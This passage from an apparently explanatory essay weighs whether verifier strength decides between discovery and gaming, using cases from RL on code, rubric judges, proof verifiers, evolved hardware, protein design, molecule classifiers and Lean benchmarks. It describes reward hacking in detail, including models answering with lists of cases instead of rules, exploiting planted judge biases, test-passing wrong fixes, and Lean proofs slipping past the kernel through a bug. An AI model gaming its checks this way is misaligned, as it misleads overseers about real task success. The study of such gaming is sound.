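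Training did reward real bugs, but they didn't spread. GRPO gives a faulty program and a correct one the same advantage if both pass, so it favors neither. It favors bugs only when every passing response in a group is faulty, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups where anything passed. The bugs were also specific to their tasks. A model that learns to write "Thought Process:" can use it on every question, but a bug that passes one task's tests usually won't help with the next. On the task that produced the most bugs, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, and samples from the untrained models already contained the same kinds of mistake.

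A follow-up trained two of the model families for 800 steps, with three runs for each set of tests, and again found no increase in the share of faulty programs. The result is fairly solid for DeepSeek-Coder but less so for Llama-3.2-1B, where the follow-up had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points over the whole run.

The reply about random noise doesn't rule out this case as a counterexample. The original tests have a positive J, and wrong programs' share of the reward didn't grow, which agrees with Rad and colleagues' model. But the model covers only random errors, and these were systematic. It also predicts that wrong programs die out, whereas their share fell in only one family and stayed flat in the other two. This verifier did little harm and the "Thought Process:" judge did a great deal, and explaining the difference requires knowing whether the learner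 could find a trick that works on many tasks. That depends on both the verifier and what the learner tends to write.

### When a more accurate reward teaches more slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model can improve more slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one. Accuracy, which seems a natural measure of verifier strength, is usually the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order.

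This happens because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model might give gibberish a score of 0 and fluent answers scores between 0.98 and 1.00, always in the right order. A trained language model writes hardly any gibberish. If it writes three fluent answers equally often and they score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, their rewards barely differ. A cruder reward model might score the same answers 1, 0 and 0.1, which puts the two worse answers in the wrong order. It ranks only two of the three pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is about 3,000 times as large, and it pushes the language model much harder toward the best answer.

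Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\text{average variance of the reward}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is over the responses the model writes at the start of training. Low variance flattens the objective, so each training step changes the model very little. The proofs describe plain gradient ascent. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges small differences, although Razin and colleagues report that the predicted pattern also appears in practice with GRPO.

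An early example may come from the robotics experiments, where the learned reward of Christiano and colleagues, trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons, worked slightly better than the true reward it was meant to imitate. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behavior that usually comes before a high reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for language models, in which a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better models.

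These results don't show that inaccurate rewards are safe. Razin and colleagues say that lower accuracy makes a reward model more prone to reward hacking, and their theorems concern how quickly the true reward rises. But the same reward model can produce high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so it can train the first well and the second poorly. How much a model improves in a given amount of training therefore doesn't depend on the verifier alone.

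### Rubrics

Many tasks in medicine or writing have no answer key, so developers write a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and have a language model judge whether a response meets each one. Gupta and Joshi review several studies of this kind of reward, which had mixed results. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. This is good evidence that verifier strength matters, but other judges, which compared answers without the rubric, still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria properly, but the criteria left out much of what made an answer good.

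In another study, researchers planted biases in judges to test whether models would find them. Models exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. Each bias was a systematic error that a model could in principle exploit, so the two exceptions suggest that a model won't necessarily game an exploitable verifier within a normal training run.

### A learned verifier for mathematical proofs

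The most impressive gains under a learned reward come from mathematics, where exact checking is supposed to have the advantage. A program can check a final answer, but a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a final answer. Models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then judge them correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward a model that writes proofs.

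Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs written by a model. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and then give it a score $s'$. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score. The verifier could game this reward, because it could invent problems in a flawed proof and still get full reward for the right score. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

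The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward, provided the output has the right format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the model's score for its own proof agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing.

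As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for the verifier to spot, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining it. The verifier analyzed and scored each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every problem it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score as its label. If it confirmed no problems, the label was 1. Unclear cases were sent to mathematicians or discarded. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human graders entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. By contrast, the reward model that led to endless rallies in Pong was not updated in this way.

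For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times. It used the criticisms to revise the proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If a single check missed an error 90% of the time and the checks were independent, all 64 would miss it about 0.1% of the time. The real rate is higher because the checks tend to miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and repeated checks by one model may be even less independent.

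Mathematical experts then graded the best proofs. They gave the system full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and on four problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. The experts' grades were not part of the reward, so the gain isn't just a high score from a lenient verifier. However, the developers arranged the grading, and all three competitions took place before the system's release, so published solutions may have reached its training data.

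### Which of these gains were discoveries

Defenders of verifier strength can also argue that a model may become more helpful or accurate under a weak verifier without discovering anything, in which case it is not a counterexample. Benchmark accuracy can rise just because a model more often gives answers it could already give, and Gupta and Joshi report a large gain on MATH-500 even from random rewards.

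This answer works well against InstructGPT. Its developers first trained it on thousands of contractors' demonstrations of the behavior they wanted, and the learned reward mainly made that behavior more consistent. InstructGPT also generalized impressively, following some instructions in other languages and answering questions about code, though both were rare in its training data. But the task and the manner of answering were still the ones the contractors had demonstrated.

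It also works fairly well against the programming experiments. A correct MBPP program just about qualifies as a discovery, like the sorting function, but the problems are basic. A higher average score also doesn't show that training produced any program the model couldn't have written before. One result from Plesner and colleagues suggests how much of the score depends on how consistently the model succeeds. With 40% noise, a single attempt had a 75.6% chance of passing all three tests, compared with 81.4% after clean training, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passed was the same. The experiments with leaky test suites are therefore better evidence that gaming isn't inevitable than that the models discovered anything.

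The backflip and the competition proofs withstand the objection. Nobody gave the robot a sequence of movements or told DeepSeek's model how to prove the problems it solved. Random noise can't account for these results either, since a learned reward model's errors depend on what it is scoring. A defender can still say that these verifiers were strong because their developers kept correcting them as the learner changed. Testing that defense would require measuring the verifier's false positives on the learner's latest outputs before knowing how the training turned out.

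## Evolved circuits, antennas and proteins

When a computer search designs a physical object, engineers can build the winning design and measure whether it works. Most language model training lacks such a check. Much of this work uses *evolutionary algorithms*, which start with a population of random designs and score each one with a *fitness function*. The algorithm then creates the next population by copying the higher scorers, making random changes and often splicing two designs together.

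The fitness function is the verifier. Some engineers compute it in a simulator and others measure a real device, while protein designers often rely on a neural network's predictions. Both discovery and gaming occur in this work, and the verifier's faithfulness doesn't reliably predict which one occurs.

### An antenna from a simulator

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes how software evolved the satellites' microwave antenna. The engineers chose the basic form, a wire antenna, and specified the performance the mission needed. The software generated random wire shapes, a simulator calculated how well each would perform, and the shapes that came closest to the requirements became the parents of the next batch.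 The first design took about ten hours of computing, according to SpaceNews.

The team used two algorithms, each with its own fitness function. One stored an antenna as a branching set of construction instructions, and the other as a list of numbers. The engineers built the best antenna from each and compared them with the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. In an earlier paper on the project, Lohn, Hornby and colleagues identify the contractor's antenna as a quadrifilar helix, which has four spiral wires. Hornby and colleagues report that both evolved antennas outperformed it.

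The evolved antenna design is a discovery, because nobody supplied the shape and the tests on the built antennas were separate from the fitness function. It is weaker evidence against the claim that verifier strength alone decides, because a defender of the claim can fairly call the simulator a strong verifier. The simulator only approximates a real antenna, but the physics of radio waves around a wire is well understood.

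The satellites' orbit then changed, which changed the requirements for the antenna. The NASA brief *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the necessary changes to the algorithms as minimal, and the team had a new design in less than a month. The first antennas still scored well on the old fitness function, but they were no longer good solutions because the task had changed, not because of any error in the simulator.

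### A radio instead of an oscillator

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Engineers usually set its timing with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors, using ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. A computer could rewire the board in under a millisecond and then score the circuit's real electrical output, so simulation errors could not affect the score.

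Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, give the fitness function. The equipment took 20 readings of the output over 2 milliseconds, and any circuit with an average frequency $f$ above 60 Hz scored

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

where $a$ is the average amplitude and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings. The target was 25 kHz. The constant $k$ converts frequency to volts, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts, so a perfectly steady signal at the target frequency earned 3 from the second term. Circuits at or below 60 Hz scored only $a$.

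Layzell had first rewarded only oscillation, but a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, so evolution had nothing to select. He therefore rewarded amplitude even when the output was just noise.

Ten of the 20 runs then produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, to earn a good score.

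The radios put out only 10 to 50 millivolts. If the formula measures amplitude in volts, the first term added at most 0.05 to their scores, and the rest came from frequency. The credit for noise probably mattered earlier, when it favored the amplifiers from which the radios evolved.

This case is hard to reconcile with the bold claim, because the same fitness function rewarded both the oscillators and the radios. A longer sampling period or a shielded room would probably have excluded the radios, as the milder thesis predicts. But the loose fitness function also helped the search succeed, since evolution could not get started under Layzell's stricter version.

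Bird and Layzell argue that the radio is only the second device ever to construct its own sensors in a way comparable to natural evolution, so for a researcher interested in sensors it may be a better result than an oscillator. It is still gaming by the standard of the original task, because an oscillator has to generate its own signal.

Even the genuine oscillators could depend on chance conditions in the laboratory. Some worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again once the computer reloaded the circuit, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the same order as before. In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as an electrical path to ground and stopped working without it.

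### A circuit that used its chip's physics

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is harder to classify than the radio. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his work with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had 100 cells and no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of a tone lasts around 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

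A string of 1,800 bits set the chip's wiring. In each generation, the computer loaded 50 such strings onto the chip one at a time. For each string, it played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the tones.

In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output counted as high or low, and evolution failed. Averaging the voltage gave credit for small improvements, but it also gave a little to useless circuits that copied the input to the output, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson therefore calibrated the formula so that these circuits scored zero.

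By generation 220, the best circuit was basically copying its input. It had clearly improved by generation 650, and by about generation 4,100 it had no visible faults. Thompson then looked for cells he could freeze without harming its performance. Some cells with no wired path to the output were necessary, and he suggests that they affected their neighbors through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. According to Bird and Layzell, the timing relied on a subtle analog property, possibly stray capacitance.

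Chip makers don't design for such effects, so there is little reason to expect the same 1,800 bits to work equally well on another chip of the same model. Similarly, the frequency of Bird and Layzell's oscillators changed by as much as 30% when they replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones.

Whether Thompson's circuit counts as a discovery depends on the goal. A manufacturer who needed a tone detector for thousands of chips could call it gaming, because it passed a test on one chip by relying on that chip's peculiarities. But Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do when it was free to use the real physics of the silicon. For that purpose it is a discovery, because the circuit does tell the tones apart. The radio fails even the narrowest version of its task.

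Both interpretations of the circuit rely on the same measurements. Thompson's test is a strong verifier for his own purpose but a weak one for the manufacturer's, and a more accurate voltmeter would not change that.

### Designing a protein against a structure predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score for the prediction. Protein designers can search for a sequence that AlphaFold2 predicts, with high confidence, will fold in the way they want. They call this method *hallucination*.

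Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used it to design rings made of several copies of one protein. The search works as follows:

1. Choose the length of the chain and the number of copies, and generate a random sequence.
2. Give AlphaFold2 that number of copies of the sequence and let it predict how they fold and fit together.
3. Compute a loss, which is lower when AlphaFold2 is more confident and the copies are more evenly spaced.
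4. Change the sequence slightly and repeat the prediction.
5. Keep the change if the loss falls. If it rises, keep the change only some of the time, so that the search can escape dead ends.
6. Return to step 4, usually for a few hundred rounds.

*Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* describes a similar search that changes one to three amino acids at a time and uses the standard Metropolis rule for step 5. This rule keeps a change that raises the loss by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, so a higher temperature $T$ makes the search more likely to accept such changes.

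The search reliably found sequences for which AlphaFold2 predicted structures with high confidence, and these structures were varied and often unlike any known protein. Wicky and colleagues tried to produce 150 of these sequences in bacteria, but almost none yielded a significant amount of soluble protein. A few were marginally soluble, but none of those had both the intended number of copies and the expected internal structure. Wicky and colleagues suspect that the search overfitted to AlphaFold2, finding sequences that raised its confidence despite having unrealistic physical properties.

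They then kept the predicted backbones, meaning the path each chain follows through space, and discarded the sequences. They used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each design, and AlphaFold2 to check whether these would still form the intended structure. The researchers tested 96 redesigned proteins, of which 71 were produced in large amounts. The median yield was 247 milligrams per liter of bacterial culture, compared with 9 before the redesign. Fifty had a size consistent with the intended assembly, and a more precise measurement confirmed the right number of copies in at least 21.

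The researchers also solved the crystal structures of seven designs, which differed from the computer models by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. These are clear discoveries, because the designers specified only the length and number of the chains, and laboratory measurements that the search had not used confirmed the results.

### The network stayed and the sequences changed

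AlphaFold2 guided the search for backbones and checked the finished sequences in the successful round, so replacing it can't explain the improvement. This time, the final sequences came from ProteinMPNN, which was not optimizing for AlphaFold2's confidence. AlphaFold2 also evaluated dozens of finished sequences per backbone, whereas the original search had run it hundreds of times and built each step on the last. Wicky and colleagues say this makes overfitting much less likely. They made both changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

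The formula for repeated sampling helps explain how a verifier can improve without anyone changing it. ProteinMPNN probably lowered both the share of wrong candidates, $p$, and the false positive rate, $\delta_{FP}$. More of its sequences could fold, and AlphaFold2 was more likely to reject those that couldn't, because no search had selected them for passing AlphaFold2.

Wicky and colleagues also tightened the filter. They raised the threshold on one of the confidence scores from 0.7 to 0.75 and required the predicted structure to stay close to the original backbone. These changes seem too small to account for the result, since a search that optimizes for confidence could probably have cleared the higher threshold too. Results from RoseTTAFold, another structure predictor, better support the claim that verifier strength decides the outcome. An updated version of it confidently predicted the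 structures of almost all the redesigned sequences but failed to do so for most of the original ones. A verifier that combined the two networks would therefore have caught many of the failures before they reached the laboratory.

Direct optimization against a learned predictor does not always fail this badly. An earlier version of hallucination used trRosetta, an older and less accurate network. The review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* reports that 62 of 129 designs from that work gave soluble protein with the predicted kind of structure. The more accurate network did worse, which would be unexpected if verifier strength alone decided the outcome. But the two success rates are not a fair test of the networks, because the more accurate one was used to design symmetric assemblies, which are a harder target than single proteins.

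A high confidence score can also hide a problem in the backbone. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* (2025) describes a search for solenoids, proteins that coil like a spring. One class, the β-solenoids, failed in the laboratory despite high AlphaFold2 confidence, perhaps because no sequence could fold into the predicted structures. The search had often settled on these designs within as few as five generations, much sooner than for the other classes. This speed, which initially looked promising, may have been a sign that the search had collapsed onto designs that could never work.

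### Binders

Drug developers often want a *binder*, a protein that attaches to a chosen target. The traditional approach scores designs with equations for physical energy, and its success rates were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association Revealed by De Novo SARS-CoV-2 Binders* (2026). Structure predictors first helped as filters for finished designs. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that assessing them with AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

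BindCraft (2025) optimizes binders directly against AlphaFold2. It works backward through the network to calculate which changes to the sequence would raise the network's confidence that the binder and target fit together, instead of trying random mutations. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, ProteinMPNN or a variant of it then rewrites the parts of the binder that don't touch the target, to make the protein easier to produce and more soluble. Finally, a version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins checks the result, and further filters remove designs with poor contacts or low confidence.

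According to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft's developers report that between 10% and 100% of designs succeeded in the laboratory, depending on the target. Those rates are far higher than traditional ones, although targets and standards for success differ between studies.

BindCraft keeps the sequence optimized against AlphaFold2 at the binding surface. If optimizing directly against this network always produced nonsense, the designs would fail to bind, but some of them do bind. So the insoluble proteins of 2022 don't show that a search will always game AlphaFold2. The same procedure also works much better for some targets than others. AlphaFold2 may be more accurate on the easier targets, which would fit the view that verifier strength alone decides the outcome, but the reported success rates aren't enough to tell.

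### A dispute over scoring models for drugs

Chemists also use search to design small-molecule drugs, scoring candidates with a learned model that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether the search exploits errors specific to the model that scores the molecules.

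Renz and colleagues split each of three sets of molecules in half and trained three classifiers. Each was a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees whose score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. The search maximized the first classifier's score. The other two served as controls, one trained on the same half of the data with a different random seed and the other trained on the other half. As the search went on, the first classifier's scores rose, while the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting biases in the first classifier, and they recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

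Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that the classifiers had disagreed before any search began. They held back a tenth of the molecules in each dataset, added close variants of them to smooth the estimates, and compared the classifiers' scores. For the molecules that the first classifier rated highest, its scores differed from those of the classifier trained on the other half of the data by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one target, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first classifier and below 0.2 on the other.

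Langevin and colleagues used these comparisons to predict what the control scores should be if the search did nothing except find molecules with higher scores. Writing $S$ for the score the search maximizes and $C$ for a control score, the prediction at step $t$ is

$$P_t(C) = \int P(C \mid S)\,P_t(S)\,dS$$

where $P(C \mid S)$ comes from the held-back molecules and $P_t(S)$ from the search. The control scores that Renz and colleagues had found so worrying did not fall below the predicted range. The datasets were also small, with between 40 and 140 active molecules each, so it isn't surprising that classifiers trained on different halves disagreed.

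The two groups disagree less about gaming than they first appear to. A high-scoring molecule that turns out to be inactive is a case of gaming whether the search steered toward the classifier's error or merely selected a molecule that the classifier already overrated. Langevin and colleagues blame the data and the classifiers, which supports the view that verifier strength matters. They also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out exploitation. No held-back molecules for that target scored above 0.6, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about what happens when a search pushes scores higher.

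They then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start, one by pairing similar molecules across the two halves of the data and the other by using larger and more conservative random forests. The gap between the scores almost disappeared. However, they also started the search from the held-back molecules, while Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database, so better classifiers may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

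Even in the repaired tasks, one of the search methods produced molecules that chemists would reject, with chains of sulfur atoms and repeated nitrogen-rich rings. The control classifiers also gave them good scores. All the classifiers had learned to predict activity, and none checked whether a molecule was stable or could be made.

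## Gaming under exact checkers

The classifiers that score drug molecules make mistakes because they generalize from small datasets. Proof checkers and programs that apply a logical rule to a list of cases instead compute an exactly defined property, and they almost never get it wrong. Systems still game these checkers, usually because the property is narrower than the task the designers had in mind, and sometimes because a fault in the surrounding software lets a result through unchecked.

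### Lists in place of rules

In the logic benchmark in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a model is given descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that trains with a red car go east. But a model can also answer "train 0 goes east", which labels both trains correctly but contains no rule. The prompt's wording excludes this answer by requiring a minimal rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes.

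An *extensional* check applies the answer to the given trains and compares the resulting labels with the true ones. This is a natural way to grade because the same rule can take many forms, so a checker can't just compare the answer with a key. The extensional check accepts both the rule about red cars and the statement about train 0. An *isomorphic* check first renames every train and car, leaving attributes such as color alone. The rule still works, but the statement now refers to nothing. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check and fails the isomorphic one.

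They tested each model once on 1,000 tasks, divided into four levels of difficulty. The table gives selected results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is what each model would have scored on the extensional check alone.

| Model | Found a real rule | Took a shortcut | Passed the extensional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% |
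| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5 chat version | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano would have scored well above GPT-5 on the extensional check, although it found a real rule in only 3% of these tasks.

The eight tested models that had not gone through RLVR took no shortcuts at any level. Weakness at the task can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o solved almost none of the hard tasks and still never resorted to a list. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* concludes that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR, but the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR may also make shortcuts possible without making them inevitable, since two models that certainly went through it, the 7- and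 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3, took none. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

GPT-5 mini provides the cleanest comparison because only the amount of reasoning changes. Going from low to high effort raised the number of real rules from about 550 to about 795 across all 1,000 tasks, and the number of shortcuts from none to 83. The extra reasoning produced about three additional real rules for every shortcut. The check was the same throughout, so its strength can't explain why the model answered one task with a rule and another with a list.

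Some of the lists were harder to spot. In one task GPT-5 phrased its list as a rule, saying that a train goes east if it contains this particular car, or that one, and so on through the eastbound trains. The researchers worry that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so the model phrased its list as one.

These answers came from finished models that were not training on the benchmark, so they show a habit the models already had. To see whether the extensional check could create the habit, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the extensional check and the other by the isomorphic check. In the extensional run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score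 leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the isomorphic run, the two scores stayed together throughout.

This is good evidence that a stronger verifier makes gaming less likely, though there was only one run with each check. The timing is some evidence against the claim that verifier strength alone decides between discovery and gaming, because the extensional check stayed the same throughout the run but the gap appeared only in the second half.

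Changing names was enough to close the loophole here, but software tests can be much harder to repair. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, in which an automated attacker looked for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks on its first attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. A language model then wrote extra tests to catch the bad fixes, but 61.9% of the time its tests also rejected the correct fix.

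### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its *kernel*, a small core program, checks that a proof establishes its statement. Many AI systems now write proofs in Lean, and developers use the kernel's results to train them and measure their progress.

Someone must first translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel checks proofs only against that translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several ways the translation can go wrong, including leaving out part of the problem. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but a widely used formal version contains only the inequality. Another Olympiad problem requires the value of a function at a particular point, but the formal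 version requires only a relation that would help to find it. In both cases, a valid proof of the formal version does not fully solve the original problem.

Arithmetic in Lean also has some surprising conventions. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. One problem in a benchmark called FormalMath concerns two sets of numbers,

$$M = \{a^2+1\}, \qquad N = \{b^2-4b+5\},$$

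where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers. The task is to show that $N$ contains everything in $M$ and something more. With $b=1$, ordinary arithmetic gives 1 − 4 + 5 = 2. In the formal version, 1 − 4 is 0, so the result is 5. In fact no choice of $b$ gives less than 5, while $M$ still contains 2. The formal statement is therefore false, and the best mathematician in the world could not prove it.

The opposite mistake makes a statement provable without solving the problem. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned an infinite word that repeats itself. The formal version specified the word's shortest period by requiring that no smaller number be a period, but it did not exclude zero. Every word matches itself when shifted by zero letters, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, including the desired conclusion.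 The benchmark's developers have since corrected the error.

Careful reading doesn't always catch such contradictions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal translation of a formula from a reference work on mathematical functions. It passed a common test, in which the formal statement is translated back into ordinary language and compared with the original. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of the statement's assumptions could not both hold. The project has since added an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

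### How common the faults are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and a program could certify the fault in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement.

Neither number is an error rate. The versions overlap, so the audit counts some faults several times. Most of the other findings are warnings about risky constructions, such as a division with no guarantee that the denominator is nonzero, and many of these are harmless. A language model that screened the warnings for one benchmark, ProverBench, dismissed about a third of them. ProverBench's use of axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, accounts for 199 of the 398 certified faults. If a file states as an axiom the claim that a prover is supposed to prove, the prover can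 cite the axiom instead of proving the claim.

The audit mainly measures opportunities for gaming, not how often provers exploit them. Many of the faults make gaming impossible because they make the statement false, and a false statement can't be proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems, and one prover then solved three of them and another solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, many of the faults had made problems too easy, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so its overall score may look reasonable even when the results on individual problems are not.

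Translation can also weaken a verifier built around the kernel. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers to mathematical questions into Lean and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5% are right, a lower share than for the simple rule-based checkers discussed earlier. Certainty about the formal statement is of limited use if the statement doesn't express the answer correctly.

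### A theorem that Lean never checked

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. DeepSeek reported that the model had solved 49 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam competition problems. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, George Tsoukalas called this a huge improvement over the previous best and asked for the proofs to validate them.

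Some of the model's proofs turned out to rely on a bug. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, it worked like this:

1. The proof uses a command called `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a way to finish the current step. The command fills the gap with a placeholder and doesn't record an error.
2. Lean would normally warn that the theorem depends on a placeholder.
3. The proof also converts ordinary numbers into *cardinals*, which describe the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. This causes a second problem, in the way Lean sorts types into levels.
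4. Lean stops processing the theorem at that point, before it issues the warning and before it sends anything to the kernel.
5. Lean reports no errors, so a grader that looks only for errors records a success.

One of the affected Putnam problems concerns an $n \times n$ grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. The task is to show that a block of 1s with $a$ rows and $b$ columns satisfies $ab \le n$. The model's proof sets up this inequality, converts it to cardinals and then uses `apply?` in place of an argument for why it holds.

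Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs. Two were for Putnam problems, from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model, and one was for miniF2F, a set of mostly Olympiad-style problems. A few days after the release, Jason Rute guessed in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that correcting the miniF2F result would remove only one solution from the model's total, lowering its score by less than a percentage point. He was more suspicious of the Putnam results because DeepSeek had described the conversion to cardinals as a common trick of the smaller model. Lean's developers later fixed the bug.

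The kernel never checked these theorems, so the failure was in the software around an exact checker. The case is still useful because the same grading setup rewarded both valid and empty proofs from the same family of models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude from it that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs can't support a claim about every loophole, and the study in which models never exploited two of the eight biases planted in their judges counts against it.

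Another weak point of this kind is Lean's `native_decide` command, which lets a proof rely on the compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of contradictions. The Lean community has released a stricter evaluator, comparator, which disallows the command and accepts only a conservative set of axioms. Comparator would not have stopped every exploit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the `apply?` bug, which operated at a lower level, as an example.

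### The easier version of an Erdős problem

In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers $d_1, \ldots, d_r$, all at least 3, such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{1}{d_i - 1} \ge 1.$$

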